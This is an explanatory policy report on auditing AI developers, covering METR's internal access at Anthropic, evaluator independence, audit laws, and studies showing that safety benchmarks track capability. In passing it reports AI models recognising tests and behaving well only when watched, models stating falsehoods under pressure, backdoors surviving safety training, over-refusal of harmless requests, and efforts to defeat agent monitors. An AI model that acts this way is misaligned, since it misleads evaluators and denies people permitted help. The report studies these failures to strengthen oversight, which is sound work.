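Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to check whether the software picks good workers.

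*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The main reason for the small number seems to be that the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such software, believes that a human makes the real decision, or is breaking the law.

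Employers also had little reason to publish their ratios. The penalty for not publishing starts at $500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the Office of the New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Most of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

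Most of these employers never got far enough for an auditor's honesty or skill to matter. A law on AI audits can avoid part of the problem by tying the audit requirement to a condition that employers cannot interpret for themselves, such as revenue. It also needs an official who looks for missing audits, since people are unlikely to complain about software they don't know a company is using.

### METR's access to Anthropic

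AI developers have mostly arranged outside checks voluntarily. The best-documented arrangement is between Anthropic and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

Evaluators used to test models mainly from outside, through the same kind of interface customers use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how that changed. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In the summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

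Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced lasting "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

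These terms are much better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under the old terms, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it altogether, but it redacted nothing.

The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list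 the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have disagreed.

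The access did uncover a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but outsiders could not have known how close that estimate was to two, or how uncertain the company was, without seeing the private report.

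METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagrees with Anthropic about a safety threshold. It accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that only checked whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have missed both points.

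### Who pays METR and who checks it

METR is funded by donations and reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It can afford to refuse them because, according to METR, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it uses large amounts of free tokens (the units in which developers charge for use of their models), and a developer could stop supplying them.

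Other evaluators set different limits on the funding they accept. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. These donations had no conditions attached, and Transluce had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Still, an evaluator that receives nearly a third of its income from one company's staff might hesitate to publish findings that would seriously damage that company.

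Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and because its people are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. Anthropic invited METR in and, as far as outsiders know, could ask it to leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic that a captive evaluator would probably have kept quiet. In May it also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public report in line with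 the second version. But outsiders cannot know whether METR softened or withheld other criticisms.

Nobody regularly checks METR's work. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. After investigating with its own security consultants, it concluded that no sensitive information had leaked. That is probably true, and METR deserves credit for publishing it, but METR is reporting on itself, as companies do when they give such assurances.

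### Government testers, compulsory audits and licences

A government institute avoids some of these problems because taxpayers fund it. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States soon created a similar body. In late 2024 the two tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports. But the tests were voluntary, and neither institute could stop a release. The British institute wrote in 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any model as "safe", so a company that advertises a government test as proof of safety is overstating the result.

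Government and private evaluators are less independent of each other than they appear. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from advising the European Commission's AI Office. If METR and the institute reach the same conclusion about a model, they may have used similar methods or discussed the work with each other.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Latham & Watkins says the maximum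 penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with its published safety framework and the law's other duties. Carbon auditors similarly check a project against a certifier's rules, but the AI developer writes many of the rules it is audited against, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak framework. The audit should still catch a developer that skips tests it promised to run, which an outside rater cannot do.

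*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits that take much of the company's information on trust to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously inside developers, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to the government. Developers could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest and, if there are enough evaluators, rotate or wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed.

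Another proposal is for governments to license evaluators. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2019) proposed requiring developers to buy oversight from private regulators whose licenses a government could revoke. Similarly, the EU already requires outside reviewers of green bonds that use its official label to register with ESMA. Standards for AI evaluators are currently voluntary. For example, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, as Transluce has done.

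Licensing makes someone responsible for checking the verifier, but it would not be enough by itself. The Gujarat auditors needed recertification every two years and still filed false reports, because the plants chose and paid them. Licensing could also exclude small research groups in a field that has few experts. Examiners would also have to decide what a competent evaluator does. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

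The table compares the arrangements. The last row describes the licensing proposal in general terms, since its details would depend on the law.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Access | Publication | Who checks the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon credit audits | Project developer | Project developer | Project site and records | Certifier publishes reports | Certifier and accreditation bodies |
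| New York hiring audits | Employer | Usually employer or software seller | Data on past selections | Employer must post a summary | Nobody routinely |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but redactions | Nobody routinely |
| Government institutes | Government, with the developer's agreement | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to | Some reports | Ministers and legislators |
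| Illinois audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Evidence of compliance | Summary and redacted report | State officials receive the report |
| Licensed evaluators | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Set by law or licence | Set by law or licence | Licensing authority |

Of the evaluators in the table, METR has the deepest access and, apart from the government institutes, the most independent income, but its position depends on Anthropic's goodwill. The Illinois auditors will have legal backing, but their clients will choose them. A state could combine legal backing with METR's level of access by appointing evaluators itself, guaranteeing them that access and letting them publish without the developer's permission. It would still have to decide who may redact dangerous information, and a developer should probably not make the final decision when the information also embarrasses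 it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may mislead even an independent evaluator with full access. Car emissions testing provides a precedent. In 2015 the American environmental regulator accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they ran. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but their results did not reflect emissions in normal driving.

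An AI model can behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to, because it may have learned during training what tests look like and which answers earn approval in them. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". METR warned in its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 that this ability might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Cotra raises the related problem that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

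If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, and recognises it again when a second evaluator runs it, the two results will agree and both will be wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would help catch a developer that misreports its scores, but they don't solve the problem of a model that behaves well only when it is being watched.

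Engineers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine what models do in real work. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators review records of both internal and public use, and suggest testing versions of a model saved at different points in training. If a bad tendency rises and then suddenly vanishes from the results, the developer may have removed it, or the model may have learned to hide it. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would not know there was anything to investigate.

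## Studies of what AI companies' safety claims measure

A benchmark score may reflect something other than safety even if the model behaves naturally and an honest evaluator runs the benchmark correctly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether higher scores on safety benchmarks come from safety work or from more capable models. Their paper shares its main title with Scholl's post but uses the word more narrowly, to mean presenting general gains in ability as progress on safety.

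### How the capability correlation works

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, so it works fairly well as a single capability score.

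They then ranked the models twice, by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, the correlation is:

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose both rankings list five models in the same order, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The tests of general ability correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average.

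In the table, a higher score on each benchmark means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
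| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general ability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

The scoring method alone can tie a calibration score to accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, while one that gives every answer with 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also rewards accuracy, so it gives the first model 0.24 and the second 0.10. Across chat models, Brier scores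 had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

### Testing the rule that Ren and colleagues propose

Ren and colleagues recommend that developers claim improved safety only if it has improved by more than the model's gain in general capability would predict. Suppose past models gained 4 points on a safety benchmark for every extra point of capability. A new model with 2 more points of capability should then gain 8 points on the benchmark. If it gains 11, the developer may claim credit for 3. The result depends on which older models are used as the baseline, just as a carbon credit depends on its baseline.

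A gain that comes from general ability can still prevent harm. If a more capable model stops repeating a false belief about drug doses, patients benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept this, and advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve anyway. That is sensible advice about what to research, but whether larger models would solve a problem anyway is a poor test of whether a claim about a product is true. A company could accurately say that its new model makes fewer medical errors, but to say that its safety research reduced those errors, it would need evidence that the research was the cause.

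Correlation across models cannot provide that evidence. The companies with the most computing power may also have the largest safety teams, in which case safety scores would rise with capability even if the safety teams had produced every gain. A developer can investigate the cause more directly by testing one model before and after applying a safety technique. Ren and colleagues know of this practice but doubt it is enough, because researchers have often dropped such controls once a benchmark became popular. A regulator could require this before-and-after test whenever a company credits its safety work for an improvement.

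A low correlation with capability does not show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have almost no correlation with capability and would be useless. The correlation is strongly negative for the weapons benchmarks, on which more capable models do worse. Ren and colleagues therefore consider these benchmarks unlikely to be used for safetywashing, but the maker of a weak model could truthfully advertise an excellent score that its model earned by knowing very little biology.

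### Whether the pattern still holds

The closest replication, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to tests of ability than to each other. The relationship with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

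One of Desai and colleagues' examples is BBQ, a widely used test of bias. A typical question tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be sexist, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report when they launch a commercial model.

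In tests of refusal, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise its refusal score by making its model less useful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a study of eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. A single underlying "safety" ability explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three separate factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. A company that calls its new model "safer" based on one benchmark could therefore mean any of several things, and might have chosen the benchmark after seeing the results.

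Truthfulness also differs from honesty. A model is truthful if what it says is correct, and honest if it says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared 27 models and found that the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with factual accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but were, if anything, more likely to state falsehoods under pressure. A developer that reports only accuracy as evidence of a trustworthy model would leave out the less favorable results on honesty.

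The link between safety scores and capability is less stable for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Its correlation with a broad knowledge test was 0.71 when the researchers weighted recognising safe and unsafe records equally, and 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones. R-Judge's official score has a worse flaw, because a model that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 real models.

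Results also depend on which models are tested. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, some from the same families, so their exact figures are also uncertain.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who had developed them. This suggests that developers' choices matter, though the knowledge tests may have missed differences in agentic skill. A less skilled model can appear safer on AgentHarm, which gives a model credit for failing at a harmful task even if it tried to complete it.

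*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) examines how much work it takes to keep a model at a fixed level of safety as it grows. In data on small text classifiers, the computing power needed to hold successful attacks below 10% grew with model size to the power of 0.6, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. In Canale's own tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, correcting false answers took about the same effort at every size. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, survived safety training at four of five sizes when the trainers did not know the trigger.

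These experiments cover a few model families and training methods, but the question is useful for checking claims. A company that reports the effort behind a result gives outsiders information that the score alone does not. Canale's survey of earlier research also found that some risks grow with model size, others shrink, and several grow or shrink depending on the test. A regulator would therefore need to examine each benchmark and its scoring method, rather than approve or reject whole subjects such as "bias" or "truthfulness", and repeat the check as models change.

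### An index of safety washing

*Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines safety washing as the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current evaluations. By this definition, a model can be "safety washed" even if its developer never advertises anything. The paper describes five ways in which test results and real behaviour can differ, and combines them into a broader check, the Safety Washing Index, which is a list of criteria for auditors.

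The index appears to be untested on real models. The paper cites published results for each of the five mechanisms, which is evidence that the mechanisms exist but not that the index can detect them. To show that, auditors would need to reach similar results when they score the same models independently, and models with bad scores would need to cause more trouble in use. ESG raters have published scores for decades and still don't reach similar results for the same companies.

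### Counting safety research from outside

Companies also cite their research as evidence that they take safety seriously. Several groups have tried to measure this research by counting publications, and each had to decide what counts as safety research.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They searched the companies' websites and looked for certain words in the titles of papers in a research archive, then sorted the results by reading titles and abstracts.

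Of the 80 papers in the final set, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Only one was about deliberately creating a misaligned model to study, and none was about controlling a model that its developers do not trust.

The total was sensitive to small decisions. IAPS's web page for the study refers to 61 papers, but the corrected report has 80 because faulty code had excluded some relevant ones. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, a Google DeepMind researcher said that the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability work. Some of the missing items were blog posts similar to updates that the study had counted for Anthropic. Delaney, who co-authored the study, said it included Anthropic's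 updates because the company's website called them papers, and preferred to let each company decide what a paper is. This avoids arguments, but it lets a company raise its count by calling more of its blog posts papers.

The largest category, work on human feedback, is also the most debatable as safety research. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but Delaney and colleagues note that it also makes models more useful to customers. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between capability and scores on one test of how well models satisfy human preferences. Excluding the category would cut the total from 80 papers to 49, but some of the excluded papers should count because they study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

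The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, uses a much wider definition. It counts work on making AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions, including work on bias, explainability and the training of users. It normally leaves out general improvements in accuracy, most research on privacy, and philosophical arguments about what fairness means. ETO's staff labelled articles by hand and used those labels to build software that sorts the rest. ETO advises readers to treat its figures as estimates because there is no authoritative definition.

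In an invented example of how much the definition can matter, Company A publishes ten papers on human feedback, four on interpretability and two on bias. Company B publishes three, six and eight on the same topics.

| What counts as safety research | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and interpretability | 14 | 9 |
| The same, plus bias | 16 | 17 |
| Interpretability only | 4 | 6 |

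Company A leads under the first definition and Company B leads under the other two, so each could publish an accurate figure showing that it does more safety research than its rival.

A company's standing also depends on whether one counts its safety publications or measures their share of its total output. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis posted on a personal website in January, covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Its author had a language model judge from each title whether the item was about safety. The share of items about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and clearly fallen at Anthropic. The author concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

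Anthropic still has the most safety outputs in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which lists 21 from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta. The two results are compatible. A company that goes from 20 safety posts out of 40 to 24 out of 80 has published a fifth more safety posts, even though their share of its output has dropped from 50% to 30%. The January author suggested that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started publishing more, and also warned that a blog post on a company's front page and an entry in DeepMind's index of papers are very different things to count.

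Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities. Citations measure influence better than a count of papers does, but famous companies attract them easily. The study also took some of its papers from the IAPS collection, so it may share that collection's gaps.

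All these counts miss unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons for secrecy, for example if a paper would teach attackers to defeat a safeguard or help a competitor build a stronger model. The counts also don't measure staff, money or computing power, so a paper that took a week counts as much as one that took a year.

### What companies write about risk

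*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks. The companies were the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model identified the statements, and people checked the results.

Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Companies most often mentioned discrimination, followed by weapons and cyberattacks. The risks they mentioned had no clear relationship to those that a panel of 272 experts considered most severe. None of the 100 largest acknowledged the danger that companies or countries might race to build AI at the expense of safety.

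The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet and Meta. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. These documents indicate which risks the companies were comfortable discussing. The sample leaves out three of the best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange.

Such studies can show what a company has admitted knowing and whether its language changes over time. A court may find this useful if the company later says that nobody could have foreseen a problem. The studies are much weaker evidence of what the company actually does. A company can manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it because its lawyers copied a paragraph from a competitor. Saeri and colleagues invited 178 companies to correct the record or supply missing documents, and only 16 responded.

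The researchers wanted to match each risk with what the company was doing about it, but the documents rarely gave enough detail. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks and 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging a specific risk.

Saeri and colleagues would require companies to report on a standard set of risks and to say which measures address each one. They cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them publish emissions in their annual reports. The study is better evidence of changed conduct than any the EU taxonomy has yet produced. But readers could compare the British companies' emissions from year to year, whereas a paragraph on misalignment in an AI developer's annual report would not show them whether the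 problem is getting better or worse.

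## A trial definition of AI safety activities

The most popular candidate for a comparable figure on AI safety is the share of computing power a developer devotes to it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

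In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of its pledged research, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the pledge it delivered.

Even full accounts might not have shown whether OpenAI kept its pledge. The pledge applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Under the same 20% pledge, a company that had 100,000 chips then and has a million now would have to commit 20,000 chips, or 2% of its present stock. OpenAI could also have argued that much of the ordinary training behind ChatGPT was alignment work.

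*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a law requiring leading American developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, on safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies misused all of it.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Companies know far more than officials about their own projects, and most projects probably mix the two. Auditors would therefore mainly check that a company had published its results and nearly all of its code. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

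This rule removes much of the reason to cheat, but it does not ensure that the research is useful. A company could comply by publishing huge, pointless experiments. The group acknowledges that a company might also keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it. The results would then be less relevant to the company's real models.

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic also cautioned that the share does not directly measure effort, because safety research often needs less computing than training a leading model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. The company says it plans to have outside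 evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Nobody can enforce a minimum share, or compare one company's 6% with another's 20%, until someone decides which work counts as AI safety. The taxonomy below is an exercise made for this report, and no government has proposed it. Its purpose is to find out where such a definition would work and where it would fail.

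### Objectives from existing classifications

Researchers have already sorted AI safety work in several ways. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) uses 15 categories from a map of safety activities made by Japan's AI Safety Institute. Some, such as improving digital literacy and supporting small businesses and start-ups, are too broad for measuring a company's safety work. Under the second, a company could count a discount for small firms as a safety activity.

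In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and sorted them by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system unreliable. They argue that a definition limited to extreme dangers would exclude many people who work on safety. ETO's definition is similarly broad.

The trial taxonomy has six objectives:

| Objective | Work it covers | Closest existing category |
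|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making a model pursue the goals its makers intend | Alignment and reward specification (ETO) |
| Understanding and control | Explaining, monitoring and restraining a model | Explainability; monitoring and control (ETO) |
| Evaluation | Testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies | Safety evaluation and red-teaming (Semitsu and colleagues) |
| Misuse prevention | Stopping people from using a model to do serious harm | Addressing societal risks (Semitsu and colleagues) |
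| Security | Preventing theft, tampering and escape | Security throughout the AI life cycle (Semitsu and colleagues) |
| Reliability and fairness | Reducing ordinary errors and unfair treatment | Noise and outliers (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh) |

Companies would report each objective separately, so that work on polite answers could not pass for work on preventing catastrophes.

### Tests an activity would have to pass

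As in the EU taxonomy, an activity on the list would be eligible, and one that also passed every test would be aligned.

To show a substantial contribution, a company would have to state in advance which danger the work addresses and what result would count as success, then report the result. Research that fails could still qualify, because nobody can know beforehand which ideas will work. For a measure already in use, such as a filter, the company would have to test the same model with and without it.

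The harm test would limit capability spillover. An auditor would divide the gain in general ability from the safety work by the gain that the same computing power would have produced in ordinary capability research. If $10 million of safety work raises a model's score on an agreed set of ability tests by 0.1 points, and $10 million of ordinary research typically raises it by 1 point, the spillover is 10%.

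The trial limit is 20%. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of computing on safety would advance capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research, a ratio of one fifth. Gan uses the same ratio to model spillover. Neither source measured the ratio, so a real regulator would have to collect data before choosing a limit.

The test would be hard to apply in law. The auditor would have to estimate what ordinary research would have achieved, and similar counterfactual baselines went wrong in carbon credits. A discovery can also help capability researchers years later, in ways nobody can trace. The trial rule therefore counts only gains that appear within a year, and the work does not count as aligned unless the company can show that spillover is below the limit.

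Some safety work would fail this test for lack of evidence, but accepting capability research as safety work is the worse mistake when the purpose is to limit capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather classify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also want a definition that still works when companies redescribe their projects and that reasonable experts mostly agree on.

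To meet the minimum safeguards, a company would need to publish a safety framework, have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and give outside evaluators access. A company missing any of these would report an aligned share of zero. Other companies would report the eligible and aligned shares of both their computing power and their staff, with separate figures for research and day-to-day operations.

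### Why spillover matters to a mandated share

Gan models a single AI developer that, at full speed, devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. The model covers the 18 months between when AI can fully automate software engineering and when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

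Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting customers' loss of service and delays to progress.

With a modest limit on lost service, customers could give up enough computing power to raise the safety share to about 15%. This would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the safety work were concentrated early in the period. If the chance started at 25%, concentrating the work early would cut it to 14%. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts.

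Suppose the developer instead moves half of its capability research computing to safety. Gan calculates that halving capability research would delay the end of the period by 4.1 months, which gives safety researchers more time. With 20% spillover, the same formulas give a delay of about 2.9 months. If the "safety" work is capability research under a new name, the spillover is 100% and there is no delay. The developer would report a safety share of 30% in all three cases.

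Gan also has the regulator fix the shares before learning how safety research works. At the same limit on lost service, not knowing this adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe without spillover, but as much as 5.9 points with it. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, so the regulator could have set a larger safety share within the limit but did not know it. In this model, measuring spillover is more useful than learning how productive safety research is.

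However, Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its computing power and that the developer has no aims of its own. Real companies do not yet keep the accounts needed to track this use. Gan points out that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, says it plans computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

### Six hard cases

In **training from human feedback**, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list a well-known paper on this method as a remedy for lack of control over AI systems. The whole category is eligible under the trial taxonomy, but ordinary commercial training fails the spillover limit because it also makes models more useful. Research on how people can supervise models more capable than themselves could pass.

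People classifying activities would disagree about training runs that serve both safety and capabilities. One run may teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to write better code. An auditor could divide the cost by the number of training examples of each kind, but a company could then add cheap refusal examples to raise its safety share. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* avoids such divisions by classifying each publication as either safety or not. Applied to a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, that all-or-nothing rule would give the company a strong reason to include just enough safety training for the whole run to count as safety.

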